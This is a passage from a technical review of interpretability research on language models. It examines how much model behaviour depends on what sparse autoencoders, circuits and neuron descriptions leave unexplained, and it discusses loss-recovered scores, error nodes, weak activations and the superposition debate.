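A simple function may still explain a unit that has no semantic label. But we can't tell from these examples how common important units without labels are. Researchers found most of them by looking for something extreme, such as the largest activations or unusually large output weights, and striking results are more likely to be published. Yu and colleagues found no more than six critical weights in any model. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in its last MLP layer, so even if six of them regulate confidence, coherence could still predict importance well among the other 3,066.

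This objection is weaker for the July 2026 study, which selected its features by a fixed rule and found some for every task. A few units can also account for a large share of a model's performance, as the critical weights show. The cases refute the claim that every important component is about a topic, but they provide little evidence about the overall correlation between coherence and importance.

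Functional descriptions need to be tested as strictly as semantic ones. The account of confidence neurons predicted that freezing the normalisation scale would remove much of their effect, and it did. A comparable test for the copying features would be to remove one and check whether the logit of the word the model is supposed to copy falls.

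## How much behaviour depends on what sparse autoencoders leave out

Confidence neurons and copying features have no topic, but researchers can still ablate them one at a time. An SAE's reconstruction error isn't divided into units like these, so researchers can't score its coherence. Instead, they look for structure in the error and measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on it.

### The substitution test

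The basic test, which SAEBench uses, replaces one layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measures the model's loss. Researchers often call the score "loss recovered" and give it as a percentage, where 0% means the reconstruction does no better than replacing the activation with zeros and 100% means it does not increase the loss.

Suppose that a model's loss is normally 2 nats, rises to 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's residual stream, and rises to 12 when zeros replace it. Zeros add 10 nats and the SAE adds 0.2, so the SAE recovers 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%, of the loss. The score is high mainly because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive. It gives a higher loss than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which would give 10.8. An SAE that raised the loss from 2 to 3 would still score 90%, even though it would cut the typical probability of the correct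 token by almost two-thirds.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed converting the rise in loss into an equivalent cut in training compute, which is more informative. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. It scored 98.2%, but when its reconstruction replaced the layer's activations, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both figures can be true because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2, for example, an SAE that raises the loss by 0.2 cancels out a tenfold increase. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) still cited the 10% figure in *Resurrecting the Salmon*.

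The figure describes average loss, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost exactly the abilities that a smaller model would lack. It also covers only one layer. A full explanation in terms of features would have to replace every layer, and the errors could then build up.

A smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee less damage either. *ReSAE* (2026) removes the part of each activation that is linearly predictable from an earlier layer and trains SAEs on the rest. These SAEs explained less of the activations' variance than ordinary ones, but preserved the model's loss better when they replaced several layers of Pythia-1.4B at once. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and the same number of active features, yet preserve different information. For example, one might keep whether the subject is plural but blur the language of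 the text, while the other does the reverse, so only the first would be much use for verb agreement.

### Comparison with random errors of the same size

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the true activation. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose information that affects the model's predictions.

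Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap between SAE errors and random errors but attributed most of it to how the random errors were chosen. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If a residual stream with 768 dimensions varied along only 100 of them, a random error would have about 13% of its squared length in those 100. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two activations from other texts, rescaled to the length of the SAE's error. These more realistic errors generally did about as much damage as the SAE's, though the comparison varied by layer.

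SAE errors therefore don't seem to be especially harmful for their size, but they do much more damage than noise in arbitrary directions. The model has to respond to differences between texts, so an error that resembles such a difference probably contains information the model uses.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Their reconstruction errors are large but change the output little. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled the errors to different lengths, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at that layer was 82. An SAE can therefore leave out much of the activation without changing the output much, although the model may be computing that output in a different way.

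### What larger dictionaries still miss

If the error consists of features that the SAE had no room for, a larger dictionary should reduce it. Gao and colleagues found that it does, but their results fitted a formula better when it included some error that remains at any dictionary size. By their formula for GPT-4, an SAE with 16 million features, 128 active at a time, leaves about 23% of the variance unexplained, and about 18% would remain however large the dictionary became. The 18% is an extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues suggest that it could reflect noise or some other kind of structure in the activations.

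Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure by fitting the best linear map from the activation to the error:

$$\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}) = \underbrace{\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Features missing from an SAE should produce linear error. Suppose an activation is the sum of two features in perpendicular directions, and the SAE has learned only the first. The error is then the second feature's contribution, which a linear map can compute from the activation.

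Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors. The SAEs shrank the activations slightly, by about 10% in Gemma, but this accounted for only some of the linear error. With the number of active features held at about 60, larger dictionaries had less linear error, while their nonlinear error was roughly the same in the middle layers of the Gemma models and somewhat lower in other layers. Larger and smaller SAEs reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

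Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features than the linear error does. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and descriptions of its features were about 5 percentage points less accurate. These differences are small, so the two kinds of error may not be sharply distinct. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

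Nonlinear error can also come from features that the SAE has learned. Many of the SAEs in this study set a feature to zero until its activation passes a threshold. If the threshold is 5, a true activation of 3 produces an error of 3, and a true activation of 6 produces no error. No linear map can reproduce an error that grows and then drops to zero. Some of the nonlinear error may therefore be weak activity of features that are easy to describe.

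Engels and colleagues also added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the SAE's reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much the loss improved. Each error improved it roughly in proportion to its size. This suggests that the nonlinear error, which is hardest to turn into features, matters about as much to the model for its size as the linear error, which probably contains missing features.

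#### Dictionaries for one subject

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text and compared them with general-purpose SAEs for the same layers of Gemma 2. On average, the medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance and recovered more of the loss. Less of the medical SAEs' remaining error was linear, which suggests that the general SAEs had missed many medical features because their capacity was limited.

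By O'Neill and colleagues' measure, nonlinear error was higher in the medical SAEs, even though their total error was smaller. The medical text was unusually uniform, since about 183,000 of the 195,000 examples were multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the style of these questions. Covering a model's whole range of text with domain-specific SAEs would also take a great many of them.

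### Error nodes

*Sparse Feature Circuits* treats each reconstruction error as a node in the circuit, called an error node, which researchers can ablate like a feature.

When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the model's performance on verb agreement was so severely disrupted that even large circuits could not reach normal performance. Removing the error nodes from attention and MLP layers did less harm. This makes sense because a residual-stream SAE reconstructs everything earlier layers have contributed, while an SAE for an attention or MLP layer reconstructs only that layer's contribution.

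The features were also necessary, since ablating a few of them eliminated the model's performance on the task even with every error node in place. Because the behaviour requires both features and errors, we can't divide it into a share due to each.

#### What the errors contribute

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post about an AI Safety Camp project, studies these error nodes in Gemma 2 2B. It uses sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", in which the next verb must agree with "girls". Setting the residual-stream errors at the last token to their means in all but the last two layers reduced performance to 0.13, on the scale where 1 is the full model's performance. Restoring the 25 or so most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised it to about 0.8, while restoring features in layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

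The errors therefore seem to affect the answer largely by helping later layers compute features, including one for a plural subject. If so, describable features depend on earlier steps that have no description.

The errors must contain some information about the subject, because the model shifted towards the other verb form when the project replaced them with the errors from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject. But removing the errors could also do some of its damage by producing unnatural activations that later layers can't process. Restoring the later features would help whether the damage came from lost information or from unnatural activations.

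The same project found that the average performance score can be misleading. The score divides by the difference between the full model's result and the result with everything set to its mean. This difference is close to zero for sentences where the model is unsure of the answer. Excluding those sentences lowered the score for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53.

#### Matching the model exactly

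Attribution graphs also use error nodes. The method replaces each MLP layer's output with transcoder features and adds an error node for whatever the features miss. With the attention patterns fixed, the resulting model's output exactly matches the original model's on the prompt being studied.

Adding a replacement model's error back makes its output match the original model's regardless of how good its features are, so the match is not evidence that the features are good. Without this correction, the largest replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* predicts the same top token as the original model on only 50% of prompts.

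Holding SAE errors fixed can also hide some effects of an ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes the errors on the normal input and keeps them at those values while it tests circuits of SAE features. In an ordinary run, ablating an early feature might change the errors at later layers, and so change the output. The test can't detect effects that occur through such changes in the errors.

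### Replacement and completeness scores

*Circuit Tracing* uses two scores to measure how much an attribution graph relies on its error nodes:

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features, as opposed to starting at an error node.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes with more weight on those that affect the output more.

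Suppose that the output gets 70% of its influence from features and 30% from error nodes, and that those features get 80% of theirs from the prompt's tokens and 20% from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the features have a combined weight of 0.7, so the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.74$$

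The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit for a path that starts at an error node but later passes through features.

Neither score depends on whether anyone can describe the features, so a graph made entirely of incoherent features could score 1 on both. The scores also take the attention patterns as given, so if an undescribed part of the model determines which tokens the model attends to, that effect doesn't lower either score.

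### The components behind a model's mistakes

A circuit can reproduce nearly all of a model's performance and still omit the components that cause its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small on the names task from earlier, in which the right answer is the name that appears only once. They used a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads and several circuits found by automated methods.

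With the omitted components set to their means, the circuits matched the model's answer on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The task has two possible answers, so whenever a circuit didn't repeat the model's mistake, it gave the right answer. The 26-head circuit was therefore slightly more accurate than the model.

To find what was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads at particular token positions that would reproduce more of the mistakes without losing many correct answers. They added 63 of these to the 26-head circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong:

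| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 99.3% | 14.2% |
| With the 63 additions | 98.9% | 75.1% |
| Original, with a constant bias towards the repeated name | 98.9% | 20.4% |

Comparable random additions reproduced 17–41% of the mistakes, so adding more heads explains only some of the improvement.

Many of the mistakes depended on the object in the sentence. The original circuit includes heads that help the model avoid the repeated name, and information about the object can interfere with them. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads had read from the object, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", with what they would have read from "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 mistakes that adding the heads had reproduced. The result doesn't show which property of the object caused the interference, or whether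 a person could describe it.

The omitted heads often determine the answer on prompts where the model makes mistakes. These are fewer than 1% of prompts, so the heads would look unimportant in an average over every prompt.

This may be partly because mistakes tend to be close calls, which small changes can flip. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. On a set of hard science questions, one circuit in Llama reproduced 80% of all correct answers but only 47% of the close ones, compared with 55% of the mistakes. On the names task, however, the circuits were still worse at reproducing mistakes. Some circuits for other tasks did not show this gap. One, in a small model that completes Python documentation, reproduced 69% of the mistakes and 66% of the correct answers.

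The choice of which outputs to measure can also hide the importance of omitted components. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce its probabilities for the most likely tokens. A test that measures only those tokens may therefore make the rest of the model look unnecessary.

### Missing features or a different kind of computation

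The reconstruction error might consist of coherent features that nobody has found yet, or of computation that doesn't divide into sparse features. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* also raises the simpler possibility that researchers are still bad at training SAEs.

There is good evidence that sparse autoencoders miss many features. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah points out that a dictionary of 13 million features included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but that a dictionary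 of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

Such features would be like the Hebrew feature in the earlier example, with little importance on average but a large effect when active. Olah suggests they could be the vast majority of features and that the rarest may be impossible to find in practice. If so, much of the error would be coherent in principle but remain undescribed.

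The other view is that some of the activation is dense, meaning that it varies along many directions at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that an SAE with a fixed number of active features captures a share of this variation that shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows. For example, if an activation varies equally along 1,000 perpendicular directions, with normally distributed values, the 50 largest components at a given token hold about 28% of the variance. With 10,000 directions, they hold about 5%. Neither the proof nor the example shows how much dense variation of this kind real models have or use.

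*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives some evidence that a list of active features is an incomplete description of an activation. The model's output hardly changes when a real activation is changed slightly, but it does change when the same is done to artificial activations built from SAE features with realistic statistics. Features could still explain this difference if the artificial activations combined them in ways that real text does not.

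The evidence for missing features is stronger, especially for the linear error, because larger and more specialised dictionaries reduce it. The nonlinear error is harder to interpret because it could be dense computation, but thresholds in the SAE could also produce some of it from ordinary features. A commenter on the AI Safety Camp project suggested repeating the verb-agreement experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors separated. If removing only the linear error caused most of the damage, missing features would be the more likely explanation. Researchers would have more to determine if most of the damage came from removing only the nonlinear error, since the model might use the information in that error or might just fail on unnatural activations.

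## Strong and weak activations of neurons in recent language models

A unit can be easy to describe when it is strongly active and hard to describe when it is weakly active, as Bricken and colleagues found with their Arabic-script feature. The description still explains most of the feature's effect on the model if strong activations cause most of that effect.

Several 2026 studies looked for this pattern in neurons, which many researchers had set aside in favour of SAE features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues' rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, the score for a neuron about which the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

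### Small circuits of neurons

*Sparse Feature Circuits* needed far more neurons than SAE features to account for verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* attributes much of this kind of gap to where researchers measured the neurons. An MLP layer multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream, and earlier comparisons used the coordinates of that vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

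These circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when the study used integrated gradients to choose the neurons. A method called RelP closed the remaining gap. For each input, RelP treats the attention patterns, the normalisation scale and part of each neuron's activation function as constants. It then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient through this simplified model. The study used the simplified model only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

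When the circuits had about 200 neurons, setting all other neurons to their means preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and setting the circuit's neurons to their means removed nearly all of it. This method, mean ablation, keeps what the other neurons contribute on every sentence, so the 200 neurons account for the difference between singular and plural sentences, not for everything the model needs to write a verb.

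A small circuit can also consist of neurons that nobody can describe. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that *Circuit Tracing* found neurons less interpretable than transcoder features. It also notes that the 2026 neuron study began with 257 neurons for one prompt about a state capital and narrowed them to 23 by manual curation and steering. Those 23 neurons may be easy to describe partly because people chose them.

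*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports even smaller groups, such as nine neurons for plural endings and seven for copying from the prompt. But its tests of these groups also left a set of "always on" neurons in place, and the most detailed tests used only prompts on which the group had already proved necessary and sufficient.

*do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory project on Gemma 2 2B, ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. The top neurons' activation patterns were often easier to interpret, and their activations peaked at an average of 7.95 standard deviations, compared with 4.13 for all neurons. However, the ranking multiplies the gradient by the change in activation between two prompts, so it favours neurons whose activation changes a lot.

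*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studied small models trained so that most of their weights were zero. A language model was more likely to find a good explanation for a weight when ablating it had a larger effect. This is direct evidence of a link between interpretability and causal importance, but the paper suggests that unimportant weights may provide too little signal to describe. In ordinary models, almost no individual weights had a good explanation.

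### Removing weak activations

In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Here $g$ (the gate) and $u$ are weighted sums of the layer's inputs. SiLU hardly changes large positive values of $g$ and brings large negative values close to zero. When $g$ is large and positive, the sign of $h$ depends on $u$, so a neuron can have strong positive and strong negative activations.

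*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. The set of zeroed neurons changes from token to token, so this doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless.

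The result could have been different. If activations were normally distributed, the strongest 7.8% would account for only 38% of the total squared activation, and the ablation would remove the other 62%. Either the activations are more concentrated than a normal distribution, or the model is insensitive to much of what the weak ones contribute. Removing the weak activations all at once also prevents them from compensating for one another.

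Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They conclude that the model depends more on stronger activations and that these are also easier to describe precisely.

The first conclusion follows partly from the size of the activations, since setting an activation of 10 to zero removes a vector ten times as long as setting an activation of 1 to zero. A fairer comparison would lower the first activation from 10 to 9 and the second from 1 to 0. Both changes remove the same vector, so any difference in damage would show whether the model is more sensitive to the neuron when the neuron's description fits.

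#### How well descriptions predict a neuron

AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions after running experiments, and Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways:

- A judge used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The comparison was with random text, which makes the test fairly easy.
- The descriptions made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.
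- A model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.

The last test is the most relevant here because errors in the simulation count more where the model relies more on the neuron. But the "restorable" damage can be less than the full damage. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was restorable, recovering 73% of the restorable part would undo 0.0058, or 58% of the total. The result also applies to neurons ablated individually, and errors could build up if simulated values replaced many neurons at once.

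### Weak activations that reasoning needs

A small rise in average loss can hide a larger effect on reasoning, where one wrong step may invalidate the steps after it. Suppose that removing weak activations gives each token an extra 0.1% chance of being a serious mistake. A 1,000-token chain of reasoning would then have a 63% chance of containing at least one such mistake.

To restore reasoning, Tigges and colleagues put back what they call double-negative activations, presumably those for which both $g$ and $u$ are negative. The activation, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) \cdot u$, is then positive but usually small, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. For example, $g = 3$ and $u = 2$ give an activation of 5.7, while $g = -1$ and $u = -2$ give only 0.54. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations would therefore remove most double-negative ones.

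If reasoning depends on weak activations, an activation's strength is an imperfect guide to its importance. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations could also miss the weak ones, because they occur when the gate is nearly closed. They might still be coherent, following a simple pattern that differs from the one behind the strong ones.

### How many jobs a neuron has

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata, who also co-wrote *Zoom In* and the paper by Tigges and colleagues, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, in the 2023 project that introduced automated descriptions, only about 1.7% of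 neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the count includes and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so its weak activations make the description broader but not arbitrary. A tool that used only the preceding text also flagged some other jobs for this neuron. They seemed unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the neuron often activates when the next word is "boat".

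These percentages give every pole the same weight, so they don't measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on the poles that nobody understands. If 3% of poles were each ten times as important as each of the others, they would account for about 24% of the total importance.

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's role differently. They trace which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later ones use it, then group activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons have only one mode, or have one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. They assume that a few connections can explain an activation. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) supports this assumption. It found that small sets of earlier components are enough to preserve neurons' activations, but did not test whether those components are necessary.

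Tigges and colleagues treat a mode as a functional grouping, and the similarity of the activating texts as a secondary question. A minor mode can matter more than its average effect suggests. For example, their Colorado neuron has a rare mode for tornadoes, which could be the neuron's whole contribution to a text about a tornado.

#### The case against superposition

Cammarata also argues that superposition, the storage of more properties than there are neurons, was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Much of the case comes from image classifiers:

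- *Zoom In* had presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should read that combination to recover it. Cammarata now reports that none do, and knows of no second published example of such a circuit.
- Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, but with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were.
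- Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for particular kinds. If superposition were the cause, smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated concepts.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more inputs in small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person could connect almost any two concepts after the fact with enough intermediate steps, so the explanation is more convincing when researchers observe the steps during training, as Cammarata has done for some neurons.

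Other researchers still hold the standard view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) treats neurons as polysemantic and superposition as a major obstacle to reading a model's weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also gives superposition as a reason neurons respond to apparently unrelated concepts.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes an intermediate position and expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs more compression. GPT-2 small, for instance, has 36,864 neurons that all write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap even if each neuron has a single clear function. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much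 interference. If this is right, studying neurons avoids the problem of superposition, which remains for the directions they write to.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

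One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The texts that activate it have little in common, and an automated description based on them doesn't mention John. But the neuron's output is coherent, like that of the reputation feature Paulo and colleagues described.

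The 1% figure can't be compared directly with earlier estimates of polysemanticity, which mostly count neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap count cases in which one activation adds unrelated concepts to the output. The John neuron would be polysemantic only by the first measure.

Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to study how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits and 20 neurons each contribute 0.4 to that lead. Removing any one leaves a lead of 4.6, so each looks unimportant, but removing 13 puts a wrong answer ahead. Describable neurons can therefore produce a behaviour together even when no single one is necessary.

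In a second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons based on the neurons' descriptions and outputs, then used them for practical tasks. They found that these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword or similarity searches. The steering result shows that some describable neurons have strong effects when amplified, but it does not show that they have stronger effects than neurons that are hard to describe.

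### The same test in other models

The 2.9% result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reversed the test in 23 open models by fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep at each token. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many. The number needed also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, which are models without separate experts.

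| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of activations that a model has to keep shows how far its performance depends on the strongest ones. Even the largest Gemma 3 model has to keep more than a fifth, so moderately weak activations matter more there than in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. The number of neurons kept determines how much a person would have to read to explain a prediction, and 286,000 per token is far too many to inspect by hand.

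These numbers are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons for verb agreement, which explain the choice between two verb forms in simple sentences when the other neurons are held at their mean activations. The test by inneratom-ai sets the removed neurons to zero and requires the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before.

#### The shared expert

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert, which processes every token whichever experts the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left it intact and kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the proportion kept was about 18%. This is consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 18%.

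Some of the shared expert's activations are also dispensable. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping only 12% of them was enough to stay within the same rise in loss. The original figure was therefore too low for the layer as a whole, but most of the active neurons can still be removed.

#### Sorting by the router

The router could also make neurons look more coherent than they would in a dense model. If it sent an expert only French text, a neuron in that expert would never receive the other languages that might activate it. A short description of the neuron would then be accurate partly because the router had restricted its inputs.

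In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective. Token grouping may not explain selectivity in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on token identity. Researchers also disagree about what routing generally corresponds to. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites evidence that experts can take part in several subject areas, and other studies linking routing to token identity.

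### Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small

If a model's normal loss is 2 nats, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 nats. This lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%, which would be hard to notice in a single sentence. But if a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, as in the earlier example, the rise would cancel the gain from roughly doubling compute. The weak activations would then account for a substantial part of the model's advantage over one trained with less compute, even though they account for only a small part of its predictions.

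The average also doesn't show where the damage occurs. A rise of 0.058 could mean that almost every prediction is slightly worse, or that 1% of tokens have a loss 5.8 nats higher, which would divide the probability of the correct token by about 330. In the second case, weak activations would be essential only on that 1% of tokens.

The choice of text matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Tigges and colleagues used, and argues that an explanation is most valuable if it can predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters suggests testing the findings on random strings of words, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The average loss could hide a large effect on such text. If the text made up 1%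 of the tokens in a test set, and removing weak activations doubled the loss on it from 2 nats to 4, the average loss would rise by only 0.02 nats.

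## Whether interpretability tools give the unexplained part its proper weight

The choice of test text is one of several decisions that affect how much of a model an explanation seems to cover. In a typical analysis, researchers train an SAE, pick some of its features, describe them from the text that activates them most, score the descriptions, drop features with small effects and report a percentage. Most of these steps tend to make the explained part look larger than it is, though some can make it look smaller.

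### Training the dictionary

Ordinary SAE training does not account for whether later layers use a feature. Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and later layers use only the second. An SAE with room for one feature will learn the first direction, because omitting it would add nine times as much squared error as omitting the second. The reconstruction error then contains everything the later layers use, even if the learned feature has a clear theme.

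Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, introduced end-to-end SAEs, the type that Lee and Heimersheim tested. They replaced GPT-2 small's activations with the SAE's output, ran the remaining layers, and minimised

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \phi \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the distribution after the replacement, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. With the same number of active features, these SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary ones did. A third type of SAE also had to keep the activations in later layers close to normal. The table compares three SAEs that do similar damage to the model.

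| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE therefore used many features that the model's predictions didn't require. The third type's features had interpretability scores similar to those of ordinary SAEs with about as many active features, and higher scores in two of three layers than those of ordinary SAEs with a similar rise in loss. This suggests that a dictionary can favour important features without losing coherence, although the scores were based only on text that strongly activated the features.

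There was also evidence that some of these SAEs changed how the model computed its output. Those trained only to match the output caused much larger errors in later layers, and two trained from different random weights learned quite different features. Adding the penalty on later activations greatly reduced both problems. Either kind of end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

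### Choosing which features to study

A dictionary has too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers search it for features related to a behaviour. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating features don't control the rate of false discoveries. If a researcher tests 16,000 unrelated features for a correlation with some behaviour at the 5% significance level, about 800 will pass by chance. The ones that also have a plausible theme are the most likely to appear as examples in a paper.

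A feature can also seem to explain a behaviour when it only tracks something that accompanies it. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) examined features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Adding a few tokens associated with each feature to non-reasoning text strongly activated 59% to 94% of the features, depending on the model and SAE. The published version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, also found in a small test that steering with such features barely changed benchmark results. If a feature responds to words like "therefore", labelling it "reasoning" greatly overstates how much of the model's behaviour it explains.

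### Reading only the strongest examples

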